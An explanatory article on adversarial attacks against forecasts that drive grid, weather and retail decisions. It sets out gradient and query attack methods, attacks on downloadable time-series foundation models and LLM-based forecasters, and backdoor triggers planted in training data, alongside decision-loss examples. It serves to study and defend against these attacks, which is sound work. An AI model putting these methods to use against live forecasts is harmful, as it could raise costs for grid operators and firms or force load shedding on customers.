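# Adversarial attacks on forecasts that drive decisions in energy, weather and sales

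## How forecasts drive decisions and where they can be corrupted

Many organisations have to act on forecasts before they know the outcome. A grid operator uses a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand to choose today which power stations will run, a weather service uses the predicted strength of a storm to decide whether to issue a warning, and a retailer uses a forecast of next month's sales to order stock. Anyone who can alter the data behind a forecast may therefore be able to alter the decision, without physical access to a power station or warehouse.

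Researchers call deliberate alterations of this kind adversarial attacks or, in the energy literature, false data injection. The idea comes from image recognition, where faint, carefully chosen noise can make a well-trained program mislabel a picture. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) applied the idea to electricity demand forecasts and asked whether altering temperature data by a few degrees could disrupt a grid operator's plans.

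### One day-ahead forecast, step by step

A forecast pipeline is the chain that runs from measurements through a forecasting model and a decision rule to an action:

measurement → transmission → cleaning → model → forecast → decision rule → action

ISO New England, which runs the power grid and wholesale electricity market in six US states, publishes enough of its procedures for an outsider to trace one forecast from start to finish. Each day it must plan enough supply to meet the next day's load forecast, which is its prediction of electricity demand. Under its *Create Demand Forecast* (2023), a staff forecaster publishes hourly figures for the current day and the next six days by 05:30, and a second set by 09:30.

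Forecasting starts with meters that record how much power people use and instruments that record the weather. The forecaster works with weather data for 23 places, from Stamford to Bangor, each paired with an airport. The data cover temperature, dew point, wind, cloud, rain and sunlight.

Little of this data goes directly from measuring instruments to the forecaster. Three commercial weather services supply the weather data, and their figures for the next day are already forecasts. Three more firms estimate the output of rooftop solar panels, which appears on the grid mainly as reduced demand. The transmission step therefore depends on other companies' models and networks, which the operator does not control.

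Cleaning the data partly relies on judgement. The forecaster checks whether the weather services agree, compares them with the National Weather Service and media forecasts if they don't, and looks up how accurate each has been over the past seven days. The forecaster also corrects the demand record. If the operator lowered the voltage during an emergency, metered demand is lower than it would otherwise have been, so the forecaster adds back 1 or 1.5 per cent for the first hour and half as much for the second.

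Then several models run in parallel. Some are neural networks, which learn from past examples how demand depends on weather and recent use. A few of these rely heavily on data from the last two days. Another method looks for up to five past days with similar weather and adjusts the demand on those days to fit the day being forecast. The forecaster combines the results, giving less weight to a model that differs from the others, then makes any manual changes that seem necessary and publishes the forecast.

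Power stations can take hours to start, so the operator decides in advance which ones will run, a process engineers call unit commitment. In its day-ahead market, ISO New England looks for the cheapest way to meet buyers' bids, a "forecast energy requirement" and a reserve margin, which is generating capacity kept ready in case demand or supply differs from the forecast (ISO New England, 2026). Before March 2025, buyers and sellers could settle on less physical supply than the operator expected the region to need. *An Assessment of the Day-Ahead Ancillary Services Market* (ISO New England's Internal Market Monitor, 2026) calls this shortfall the energy gap. Since then, the market's own calculation has included the load forecast (Withers, 2026, *Day-Ahead Ancillary Services*).

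ISO New England's *Perform Reserve Adequacy Analysis* (2024) describes a further check in the afternoon. The forecaster takes the market's result, replaces the demand that buyers bid for with the demand that the operator forecasts, and looks for a shortfall. If supply does not cover the forecast plus reserve, the forecaster orders more plants to start up, choosing those that cost least to start and to hold at minimum output.

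If actual demand differs from the forecast by more than 400 megawatts (MW) and looks likely to stay there, the forecaster updates the forecast, though by then it may be too late to start a slow plant. Forecasts that are too high also cause problems, because surplus electricity on the lines can damage equipment. ISO New England's *One factor rises above the rest when accurately predicting future energy use* describes an unforeseen July cool spell that cut demand sharply. Decision loss, measured in a later section, is the extra cost of acting on a forecast rather than on the truth.

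### Single numbers, ranges and horizons

A point forecast gives one number for each hour, say 15,500 MW at 6 p.m. A probabilistic forecast gives a range of possible values and their chances. *Prototype Methodology for 7-Day Probabilistic Load Forecast* (Roberts, 2026) describes one under development at ISO New England. In a worked example, demand has a 10 per cent chance of falling below 15,050 MW and a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 15,950 MW. In a trial of about three months, demand fell below the day-ahead forecast's 10 and 90 per cent lines about 11 and 91 per cent of the time, close to the intended shares, although the winter forecasts tended to be too low.

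That range blends two methods, weighting each by the square of its own range's width, so a method whose range is twice as wide as the other's gets four-fifths of the weight. This is sensible caution when the widths reflect real uncertainty. But corrupted inputs that widened one method's range would gain influence over the result instead of losing it.

An ensemble is a set of forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the prediction is. Roberts runs the load models on 31 versions of a weather forecast to get 31 demand curves, but does not treat them as probabilities because the versions are not equally likely.

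The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast reaches. MISO, which operates the grid across much of the central United States, makes its day-ahead forecast at 2 p.m. with a lead time of 10 hours (Jiang, Ghesmati and colleagues, 2026, *LAF-Net*). Its horizon therefore runs from 10 to 34 hours.

### Changing the inputs on purpose

An adversarial perturbation is a change to input data, usually small, that an attacker chooses in order to move a model's output in a particular direction. Write x for the honest inputs and f for the trained model, so that the honest forecast is f(x). The attacker adds a change δ, and the operator gets f(x + δ) instead. A perturbation budget limits the change:

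‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for some measure of size, and ε (epsilon) is the limit, or budget. Without a budget, an attacker could trivially wreck a forecast by entering a temperature of 200 degrees, but anyone glancing at the data would spot it.

How a change is measured matters as much as the limit placed on it. Chen and colleagues list a cap on how many values change, a cap on the average change and a cap on the largest change. With 24 hourly temperatures, a two-degree cap on the largest change lets the attacker shift every hour by two degrees, while a cap on the count might let the attacker change three hours by any amount. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) instead limits the number of local demand forecasts that the attacker can corrupt. A change within the limit can still look absurd. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability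 to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026), Kortmann and Cramer altered the inputs of an electricity price forecast and then had to remove solar power at night and negative demand, which would have given the attack away.

Kortmann and Cramer also distinguish untargeted attacks, which push the forecast away from the true value, from targeted attacks, which push it towards a wrong value the attacker has chosen. Their targeted attack aims for a forecast that flips the day's predicted price curve around its average and triples the swings. If the average is €80 and the model predicts €100 for some hour, the attacker aims for €20, so that a factory buys power when it is expensive.

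Attacks also differ in their timing. An evasion attack alters the inputs of a model that is already trained. Data poisoning alters the training data, so the damage is done before the day of the forecast. In *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), an experiment on traffic data, the attacker plants patterns at 3 per cent of the time points in the training data and in 30 per cent of the data series at each. This creates a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until a short trigger, here four time steps long, appears in its inputs. A backdoor therefore requires control of both the training data and the later inputs (NIST, the US standards agency, 2025). In practice, evasion and poisoning can be hard to separate. Some of New England's models rely on the last two days of data, so a false reading that stays in the record can also distort the next forecasts.

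Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows its parameters, the numbers set during training, while a black-box attacker knows only its data, its outputs or its general type. Chen and colleagues' black-box attacker can make up for the missing parameters by training a stand-in model on similar historical data, or by sending the real model a limited number of trial inputs and observing its outputs. NIST would call an attacker who knows the type of model "gray-box", so a result labelled "black-box" may assume more knowledge than NIST's definition allows.

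*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), a study of energy forecasting, describes black-box attacks as the most realistic and white-box attacks as feasible if the attacker is an insider or the model is public. A public model is now a realistic possibility, since anyone can download ready-made forecasting models. NIST still studies white-box attacks because they show how a system performs in the worst case.

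### Other ways for a forecast to go wrong

Forecasts can be wrong without an attack. Jiang and colleagues found that in March 2025 the two vendors that supply MISO's load forecasts both predicted too little load at the daily peak, by about 1,700 and 1,790 MW on average. Two sources can therefore agree closely and both be wrong, which limits what an operator can learn by comparing them.

A broken sensor puts false data into the pipeline by accident. If the thermometer at Worcester's airport sticks at 30°F on a mild day, the demand forecast may be wrong, but nobody chose the direction or timing of the error. Someone who tampers with a thermometer by hand can produce the same reading. In the case of a weather sensor at a Paris airport, discussed later, the dispute is over the instrument itself.

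An attacker can forge the final forecast after the model has produced it. For example, an intruder in the operator's systems might replace an approved forecast of 18,000 MW with one of 16,000 MW. Hardening the model against perturbed inputs would not prevent this.

People can also misreport what they expect to do. British wind farms tell the grid operator an hour ahead how much they will generate, and the operator pays some of them to switch off when the lines out of Scotland are full. *Strategic behaviour by wind generators* (Intini and Waterson, 2023) studied 509 days in 2018 and 2019 and found that Scottish wind farms overstated their output more when a paid switch-off was likely. The payment averaged almost £70 per megawatt-hour, against a lost subsidy of under £50, and farms that overstated their forecasts were paid for power they would never have generated. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported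 the same pattern from its newsroom's own investigation. According to City A.M.'s *Ofgem to investigate claims of wind farms overcharging billpayers millions*, that investigation found that 40 of 121 wind projects overstated their output by 10 per cent on average.

Wind is hard to predict, and NESO, the British grid operator, notes that wind farms' declarations are on average less accurate than those of other generators. But honest errors would not obviously grow with the chance of being paid, so that correlation is stronger evidence of dishonesty than the size of the errors. NESO (2025) cites a grid code that requires a declaration to be the generator's best estimate.

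An outage removes the forecast. If every weather feed failed at 5 a.m., New England's forecaster could rely entirely on the previous forecast, which would work well in settled weather but badly in changeable weather. NIST calls a deliberate outage an availability attack and distinguishes it from an integrity attack, which leaves the forecast in place but makes it wrong.

| Step | What can corrupt it |
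|---|---|
| Measurement | Broken sensor; tampering with an instrument |
| Transmission | Evasion through an altered data feed; outage of a feed |
| Cleaning | Evasion, if altered values pass the checks; poisoning of the historical record |
| Model | Poisoning, which takes effect in training; ordinary forecast error |
| Forecast | Forgery of the final figure; outage of the forecasting system |
| Decision rule | A participant's false report of its own plans |
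| Action | Direct attacks on equipment, which need no false forecast |

### Who would gain

A trader who knows about a forecast error before other traders do can profit from it. If a load forecast is too low, too few plants may be ready and prices may jump on the day, which benefits anyone who bought power in advance. Load, wind and solar forecasts are also inputs to price forecasts, as Kortmann and Cramer note, so corrupting one forecast can introduce errors into others.

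Suppliers have a more direct interest in a high load forecast. It raises the amount of physical supply that New England's market must secure, and generators are paid for meeting that requirement. These payments came to about $1 billion in the new market's first year. They give generators an incentive to want inflated forecasts, but they aren't evidence of fraud, and ISO New England's Internal Market Monitor judged the market's costs consistent with competitive behaviour.

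A competitor gains when a rival factory runs its machines while electricity is expensive, or a rival shop fills its warehouse with the wrong goods. Criminals could demand money to restore a forecast or to leave it alone, or could sell their access to a trader. A hostile state might want the disruption itself. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, false temperatures led in some cases to load shedding, where the operator cuts off customers to keep the grid stable. An insider may share any of these motives, or act on a grudge or a bribe, and already has access and knowledge that outsiders would have to obtain.

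Published attacks on forecasting models are mostly simulations. Researchers take stored data, train or download a model, alter the inputs on their own computers and record how far the forecast moves. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) does this with white-box access to four models on three public datasets. Chen and colleagues also simulate the power system, but they use a cap on the size of the input change in place of human checks, such as those in New England, where people compare three weather services every morning.

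Even experiments that aim for realism make substantial assumptions. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to altering incoming data at selected moments, with no control over the model, its training data or the alarm system. But it also gives the attacker white-box access and replays old household electricity records as though they were arriving live. At the attacked moments, which were fewer than one in ten, forecast error rose to as much as 2.42 times the baseline.

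## How a small change to the inputs moves a forecast

The simplest forecasting model is a weighted sum, and it already shows how small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a load forecast multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results to a constant b:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If an attacker changes each input by δᵢ, the forecast moves by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ, whatever the honest inputs were. Under a budget that lets every input change by at most ε, the attacker gets the biggest rise by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting it wherever the weight is negative. Every term then pushes the same way:

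largest shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If a forecast gives each of 24 hourly temperatures a weight of 10 MW per degree, an attacker who raises all 24 by one degree moves the forecast by 24 × 10 = 240 MW. If faulty thermometers instead add or subtract one degree at random, independently each hour, most of the errors cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) shift is 10 × √24, or about 49 MW. The chance that all 24 random errors have the same sign is about one in eight million.

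With n equal weights, a chosen change moves the forecast √n times as far as a typical random one, so the gap grows with the number of inputs. New England's forecasters use weather data for 23 places, and 24 hourly temperatures for each would make 552 inputs and a ratio of about 23. Unequal weights narrow the gap, but a test that adds random noise to the inputs will still understate what a deliberate attacker could do. A test that adds one degree to every temperature can also understate it. If half the weights were −10 instead of 10, that test would not move the forecast at all, but an attacker who matched the signs of the weights could still move it by 240 MW.

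### From weights to slopes

In a neural network, each input has a slope rather than a fixed weight. The slope is how much the output would change if that input rose slightly while the others stayed the same. The list of all the slopes is called the gradient. The software that trains networks can calculate it, so a white-box attacker can get it with little effort.

The attacker picks a loss L, which measures the distance between the forecast and some reference y, and moves every input by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss:

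δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The symbol ∇ₓL stands for the slopes of the loss with respect to the inputs, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. Researchers call this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. In the temperature example, it finds the 240 MW shift in one step.

A network's slopes change as its inputs move, so the best direction at the start may be wrong further along. The iterated form takes smaller steps of size α, recalculates the slopes after each one and trims any change that exceeds the budget:

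δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ + α × sign(∇ₓL(f(x + δₖ), y)), −ε, ε)

Projected gradient descent (PGD), a widely used version, starts from a random point within the budget so the search is less likely to get stuck.

The extra steps don't always help. Su, Bao and Zhang, in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, attacked the TimesNet model on hourly road-traffic data, with a budget of 10 per cent of each value. One full step raised the mean squared error by 86 per cent, and so did ten smaller steps. That would happen if the slopes kept their signs all the way, as they do in a linear model. PGD raised the error by only 60 per cent, probably because ten steps of a tenth of the budget can't bring a change that starts on the wrong side of zero to the limit.

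### Attacking before anyone knows the outcome

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, write untargeted and targeted attacks as one problem, which is to choose δ so as to maximise

σ × L(f(x + δ), y)

The attack pushes the forecast away from y when σ = +1 and pulls it towards a target y that the attacker chooses when σ = −1. Each target is the model's forecast on unaltered inputs, multiplied by a number a, plus an offset. Setting a = 2 doubles the forecast and a = −1 flips its sign, while an offset that grows with time makes it drift.

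An untargeted attack is meant to increase the forecast's error, but the error depends on an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Several experiments give the attacker that outcome. Su and colleagues calculate their slopes from the true future values, and Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, set their target 10 per cent above the true future values. This is reasonable for measuring a model's weakness, but nobody could run either attack in that form against a live forecast.

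Zhang and colleagues use the model's forecast from the unaltered inputs in place of the true value. At those inputs, the squared distance between the model's output and this original forecast is zero, and so is its slope. The slope therefore gives the one-step method no direction in which to change the inputs, so the attacker must start from a random point.

An attacker can also just push the forecast up or down. Raising the New England-style forecast by 240 MW requires no knowledge of tomorrow's demand, but the damage depends on the error the forecast already had. A forecast that was 100 MW too high ends up 340 MW too high, while one that was 240 MW too low becomes correct.

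Changing part of a forecast can be harder than changing all of it. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the model TimesFM, PGD cut the distance between the forecast and scaled, flipped or drifting targets by 58 to 80 per cent on average. When the target changed only a quarter or half of the forecast period, PGD cut the distance by 27 to 47 per cent. Against another model, UniTS, an attempt to shift one quarter of the forecast left it about seven times as far from the target as it was without an attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models smooth over local changes. But an attacker can always match the unattacked result by leaving the inputs alone, so a result this bad also suggests that the attack searched poorly, and it is weak evidence that UniTS is robust.

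### Overlapping windows, live data and visible jumps

Forecasting models take a sliding window of recent data as input. If a model uses the last 96 hourly readings, the reading from noon on Monday appears in 96 successive windows. An attack that alters each window separately may raise that reading in one window and lower it in the next, but the reading should have the same value in both if they draw on the same stored record.

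Su and colleagues require each reading to be changed in the same way in every window that contains it. Their method adds up the slopes from all those windows and uses the total to change the reading. Across four models, it raised mean squared error by 10.9 per cent on data from electricity transformers, 25.7 per cent on electricity use and 9.5 per cent on traffic. Much of the electricity-use figure comes from one model, iTransformer, whose error rose by 56 per cent, against 15 to 24 per cent for the other three. The best rival methods raised error by 6.4, 8.4 and 3.1 per cent, but they were at a disadvantage because Su and colleagues made them consistent by picking at random among their conflicting changes.

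An attack does much less damage when its changes must be consistent from one window to the next. On the traffic data, most of the rival attacks raised TimesNet's error by 60 to 105 per cent when they could change each window separately, compared with 15 per cent for the consistent attack. Many published results come from attacks without this constraint and may overstate what someone altering a live feed could achieve over several days. An attacker who wants to spoil a single forecast can avoid the constraint, but must alter the whole window at once, including readings that the operator has already stored.

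An attacker still couldn't carry out the consistent attack live, because it needs data from up to 191 hours after the reading it alters. To choose the change for one hour, the attack uses every 96-hour window containing that hour and the 96 hours that follow each window.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues addressed the timing problem in the attack on household electricity data described earlier. Their attacker sees a rolling buffer of recent readings and uses a model to forecast one step ahead. The model also produces a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the next value, and the attacker acts when that interval is among the widest of recent ones. The researchers describe a wide interval as a sign of high confidence, though it normally means the opposite. In effect, the attacks happen when demand is volatile, and many of them happened at peaks.

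This matters for the 2.42-fold increase in error, which came from 25 homes in Austin, Texas. That figure compares the attack with another attack that ignores the interval, not with the clean forecast. On a second dataset, from a single household, the largest ratio was 2.17. Volatile moments are harder to forecast anyway, so part of the difference would probably exist without any attack. The experiment suggests that an attacker can pick moments as the data arrive, but it doesn't show how much of the error comes from the altered readings.

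Sudden jumps also give an attack away. Temperature rarely rises by two degrees, falls by two and rises again in consecutive readings, yet a sign-based attack can produce that pattern. Feng and colleagues addressed this with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a series as a sum of slow and fast waves. Their attack adjusts the inputs to bring the forecast closer to the attacker's target, while penalising differences between the waves in the altered inputs and those in the originals.

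Tests of the attack covered six datasets on weather, electricity use and transformers, with a budget of 0.25 on rescaled data. On the weather data, the attack cut the average distance between the PatchTST model's forecast and the attacker's target from 0.216 to 0.086, while PGD cut it to 0.125. Most of the improvement over PGD came from optimising the altered series directly instead of following the signs of the gradient, since the same method without the frequency term reached 0.093. These figures measure how well the attack steers the forecast, not how much harder it is to notice.

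### Attacks without the model's parameters

A black-box attacker can calculate slopes on a stand-in model, or substitute, but the altered inputs may work less well on the real one.

Su and colleagues used each of their four models in turn as the substitute and attacked the other three. The consistent attack raised error by 6.5 per cent on the transformer data, 8.0 per cent on electricity use and 2.1 per cent on traffic. These rises were between two-fifths and four-fifths smaller than those from the white-box attack. They also depended on the substitute. On the transformer data, using SegRNN as the substitute raised the other models' error by an average of 9.0 per cent, while using TimesNet raised it by only 4.0 per cent.

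An attack that badly damages one model's forecasts can have almost no effect on another's. The inconsistent one-step attack raised TimesNet's error on traffic by 86 per cent, but it raised the average error of the other three models by only 0.2 per cent and slightly improved SegRNN's forecasts. Such an attack exploits quirks of one network. Su and colleagues' method produced changes that looked much more alike from one substitute model to the next, which may be why they transferred better. However, all of these models learned from the same training data, and an outside attacker would probably have to use a substitute that matches the target less closely.

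The other approach is to query the real model repeatedly. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates each slope by nudging one input up and then down and comparing the two results:

slope ≈ (L(x + h) − L(x − h)) / 2h

Estimating one full set of slopes for an input window of 128 values takes 256 queries. Zhang and colleagues allowed 500, not quite enough for two full sets, which may explain why ZOO was the weakest attack they tried. Another method, SimBA, doesn't use slopes. It picks a random direction, tries a small step forwards and then backwards, and keeps whichever step helps the attack. SimBA worked best when each step changed a short stretch of the series in a wavelike pattern (a wavelet), and less well when each step changed a single reading.

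*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* lists evolutionary search as another option. The attacker tries many random variations, keeps the best and varies those again. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) reports that query attacks also work on forecasters built from language models, and describes one, DGA, that misleads them with small input changes.

How practical this is depends on the attacker's access to forecasts. A forecasting service that anyone can call online might answer 500 queries in minutes. A grid operator that publishes two forecasts a day would take 250 days to publish 500, and the weather would be different each time.

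### Pretrained forecasting models

Time-series foundation models are networks trained on large collections of data from many fields, so that users can apply them to a new series without further training. Outsiders can download these models, which makes white-box attacks realistic.

Zhang and colleagues tested six forecasting models: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. They used eight datasets, including electricity, solar power, weather and sales, and gave each model 128 past values. The attacker could change the most recent 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of those values, each by up to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the variance of the input series. The table shows the increase in forecast error as a multiple of the error on unaltered inputs, averaged over these limits. A value of 1.00 means the error doubled. The first number in each cell is for PGD, which has full access to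 the model, and the second is for SimBA, which can only query it.

| Model | Electricity | Solar power | Weather | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27.25 / 1.45 | 48.79 / 3.03 | 38.32 / 2.19 | 45.28 / 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.43 | 0.04 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.71 |
| UniTS | 0.18 / 0.00 | 0.34 / 0.06 | 0.40 / 0.04 | 1.46 / 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 / 0.06 | 1.05 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.13 | 1.16 / 0.40 |
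| Chronos | – / 0.05 | – / 0.63 | – / 0.19 | – / 0.58 |
| TabPFN-TS | – / 0.53 | – / 1.64 | – / 1.25 | – / 2.17 |

TimesFM was among the most accurate models on clean data and by far the easiest to disrupt. On the electricity data, its clean error was about 27 per cent of demand, and the attack multiplied that by 28, to an average of more than seven times demand. Errors this large would be hard to exploit because no forecaster would publish forecasts that far off. A subtler attacker would aim for a much smaller error.

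The budget is a multiple of the variance, which is in squared units, so the limit depends on the scale of the data. If temperatures have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, their variance is 100, and a budget of 0.25 times the variance would allow changes of 25 degrees, or 2.5 standard deviations. If the data have a standard deviation of 1, the same rule allows changes of a quarter of a standard deviation. Every model faced the same budgets, so the comparison between models is more informative than the absolute numbers.

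SimBA damaged TimeMoE more than PGD did in all four columns, despite using less information about the model. An attacker with full access could also run SimBA, so the PGD figures make TimeMoE look more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's internal switching between sub-networks disrupts the slopes that PGD follows. Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert numbers into discrete bins, which leaves no smooth slope to follow, so the study attacked them only through queries. UniTS held up best against query attacks. Zhang and colleagues credit its training on several tasks at once, though they didn't test that explanation separately.

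The most recent readings had the most influence on the forecast. This helps an attacker who can alter new data but not old records.

Two studies reached opposite results on whether longer input windows make forecasts more vulnerable to attack. Zhang and colleagues found that lengthening the window from 128 to 512 past values improved forecasts on unaltered inputs but increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold when the attacker could change half the values. Su and colleagues found that attacks weakened as they lengthened the window from 48 to 120 hours. Both results may be correct, because Su and colleagues tested only one model, SegRNN, over a much narrower range of window lengths.

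### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Poisoning changes the model's weights. Suppose someone falsifies past demand records so that the model learns a weight of 9 MW per degree instead of the correct value of 10. On a day when all 24 hours are 10 degrees warmer than normal, the forecast is 24 × 10 × 1 = 240 MW too low, even though every reading that day is correct. The error is zero on a day with normal temperatures, so a check in mild weather would miss it.

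A backdoor lets the attacker control when the error appears. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first backdoor for models that forecast several series at once. The attacker edits the same share of the training data as in the traffic experiment described earlier. Each edit replaces four readings with a trigger, which is a small pattern added to the last unaltered value. It also replaces the next seven readings with the pattern the attacker wants the model to predict. After training on many such pairs, the model forecasts the attacker's pattern whenever the trigger appears in its inputs.

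The attacker alternates between training a substitute model on the poisoned data and adjusting the triggers to work better against that model. The attacker edits the data at times when a clean model already forecasts badly, because Lin and colleagues found those times easier to corrupt. A limit of 0.2 standard deviations keeps the triggers small, and a further penalty makes them fluctuate like ordinary noise. Each trigger depends only on earlier readings, so the attacker can prepare it before the live data arrive.

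Lin and colleagues tested three models, each forecasting 12 steps ahead, on three sets of Californian traffic data, one of weather and one of transformer readings. On the first traffic dataset, the average distance between the forecast and the attacker's pattern fell from 35.6 to 17.5, while the error on clean data rose only from 17.3 to 18.2. The backdoored models therefore predicted the attacker's pattern about as accurately as they predicted real traffic. A random trigger inserted at random times reduced the distance to 22.0, so much of the effect didn't require the more elaborate method. The potential harm is limited because the planted pattern could differ from the last genuine value by at most 0.4 standard deviations.

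With BACKTIME, the false pattern starts straight after the trigger. In *Beyond Immediate Activation*, the attacker can make the pattern appear at a chosen position later in the forecast. In an electricity forecast, for example, a trigger at midday could distort only the evening peak. In the paper's experiment, the attacker has the whole training dataset but doesn't know which model the victim will train on it.

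*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended backdoors from forecasts of 12 steps to forecasts of 720, or 30 days of hourly data. A short trigger loses its influence over a long forecast, so the attack places pieces of the trigger in the series that most affect the target, at the delays where each series correlates most strongly with the target. It also gives the few poisoned examples extra weight in training. Across seven datasets and six models, mostly at 96 steps, the forecasts' average distance from the attacker's pattern was 0.288, compared with 0.673 for BACKTIME. Error on clean inputs rose by less than 1 per cent, and the attack still worked with 1 per cent of the training examples poisoned.

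That comparison favours the newer attack because it gives the attacker more control. BACKTIME only edits data, whereas Xiang and colleagues assume that the victim has outsourced training to a company the attacker controls, so the attacker can also change the training procedure. The attacker could later deliver the trigger by tampering with a few smart meters or a data feed. An organisation that trains its own model on its own records isn't exposed to this version of the attack.

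The victim can try to remove a backdoor by training the finished model further on clean data. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on three datasets, this removed 18 to 52 per cent of the backdoor's effect when they used 5 per cent of the original training data, and 86 to 95 per cent when they used half. Accuracy on clean inputs barely changed in either case, so the victim can't use it to tell whether the backdoor is gone. Lin and colleagues reported that two anomaly detectors did little better than chance at finding their edits. But when Xiang and colleagues ran the same detectors on six datasets, they found the poisoned series noticeably better than chance on three, including a set of transformer readings that Lin and colleagues had also tested.

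All of these backdoors aim to give the forecast a particular shape, regardless of how much that harms the victim. *Mind the Intention* (2026) instead designs backdoors around the task the forecast is used for, which here is running a local electricity network.

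## When a wrong forecast becomes a wrong decision

The harm an attack does depends on the decision rule that turns the forecast into an action. An attack can double a forecast's error without changing what anyone does, or barely move the forecast and still cause an expensive mistake.

To calculate decision loss, the extra cost of acting on a forecast rather than on the truth, write ŷ for the forecast, y for the truth, a(ŷ) for the action the rule picks from the forecast, and C for what an action costs given the truth:

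decision loss = C(a(ŷ), y) − C(a(y), y)

If the rule always picks the cheapest action for the figures it receives, decision loss can't be negative. It is zero whenever the forecast and the true values lead to the same action. Unaltered forecasts can also cause decision losses, so the damage from an attack is the cost of acting on the altered forecast minus the cost of acting on the original. That damage is negative if the attack happens to correct an existing error.

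A forecast can have a lower error than another and still have a higher decision loss. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the example of a choice between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on a measure x of conditions such as the weather. The best choice switches at about x = 1. A line that fits the cost data closely puts the switch at x = 4, so a driver who relies on it takes the wrong route whenever x is between 1 and 4. A second line fits the data much worse but puts the switch at about x = 1, so it leads to nearly the best decisions.

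### Thresholds

Suppose a port can secure its cranes before a storm at a cost of 10, and will lose 100 if a storm hits unsecured cranes. If the probability of a storm is p, leaving the cranes alone costs 100p on average. Securing them is cheaper when 100p is more than 10, so the port should act when p is above 0.1. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule:

protect if probability > cost of protection ÷ loss avoided

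If an attacker lowers the forecast probability from 0.15 to 0.08, the port leaves its cranes unsecured. Assuming 0.15 was correct, its expected cost rises from 10 to 15, a decision loss of 5. If the attacker lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.30, the port still secures its cranes and the decision loss is zero, even though the forecast has changed by more than four times as much.

The easiest decisions to flip matter least on average. Pushing a probability of 0.60 below the threshold would produce an expected loss of 50, but it requires a change of more than 0.50. The harm on any single day can still be large. If an attacker hides a 15 per cent risk and the storm arrives, the port loses 100 instead of 10. An attacker with a better forecast than the port's could wait for such a day.

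The same false probability affects users differently. Lowering the probability from 0.60 to 0.30 wouldn't change the port's decision, but it would change the decision of a builder who can pay 40 to avoid a loss of 100.

### Order quantities

A shop that orders stock before it knows demand has no threshold to protect it, because every change in the forecast changes the order. Economists call choosing how much to order the newsvendor problem. Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs the shop 6, each unsold unit costs 2, and demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

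Ordering one more unit saves 6 if demand turns out to be higher than the order and wastes 2 if it doesn't. The shop should keep adding units until these balance, which happens when the chance that the order covers demand is

6 ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.75

The 75th percentile of a normal curve is 0.674 standard deviations above the mean, so the best order is 100 + 0.674 × 20, or about 113.5 units. Liu derives an equivalent rule from the cost of ordering a unit, c, and the penalty for a lost sale, p. The order should cover demand with probability (p − c)/p, which is again 0.75 if c is 2 and p is 8.

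To find the expected cost of any order q, let z = (q − 100)/20. Write φ(z) for the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ(z) for the area to its left. Then:

expected shortage = 20 × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))]

expected surplus = q − 100 + expected shortage

expected cost = 6 × expected shortage + 2 × expected surplus

The table shows what happens when an attacker shifts the whole demand forecast by 20 units in either direction while real demand stays the same.

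| Forecast mean | Order | Expected shortage | Expected surplus | Expected cost | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (honest) | 113.5 | 3.0 | 16.5 | 51 | 0 |
| 80 | 93.5 | 11.7 | 5.1 | 80 | 29 |
| 120 | 133.5 | 0.4 | 33.9 | 70 | 19 |

Both false forecasts are wrong by 20 units, but the low one does about 50% more harm because shortages cost more than surpluses. Small shifts do little damage because expected cost changes slowly around the best order. Lowering the forecast by 5 units costs the shop about 1.7, or one-seventeenth of the loss from lowering it by 20.

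An attacker can also change the forecast's spread without changing its mean. If the forecast gives a standard deviation of 10 instead of 20, the shop orders 106.7 units and its expected cost rises from 51 to 54. A check that measures only errors in the mean would miss this attack.

### Schedules

Factories and grid operators often use linear programmes, which find the cheapest plan when costs and limits are proportional to the quantities. Suppose a factory must use 2 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity over two hours, with at least 0.5 MWh and at most 1.5 MWh in each hour. The true prices are €60 per MWh in the first hour and €100 in the second. Using 1.5 MWh in the first hour and 0.5 MWh in the second costs €140, while the reverse costs €180.

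The feasible region is the set of all plans that stay within the limits. In this example, it is a line segment with those two plans at its ends. In larger problems, it is a many-sided shape, and at least one cheapest plan always lies at a corner. A false forecast therefore changes the plan only if it makes a different corner look cheapest.

If an attacker adds €50 to both forecast prices, €60 and €100, the first hour still looks €40 cheaper and the factory's plan stays the same. If the attacker adds €21 to the first price and subtracts €21 from the second, the forecast becomes €81 and €79. The factory then switches to the second hour and pays €40 more, even though the error in each hour is less than half as large.

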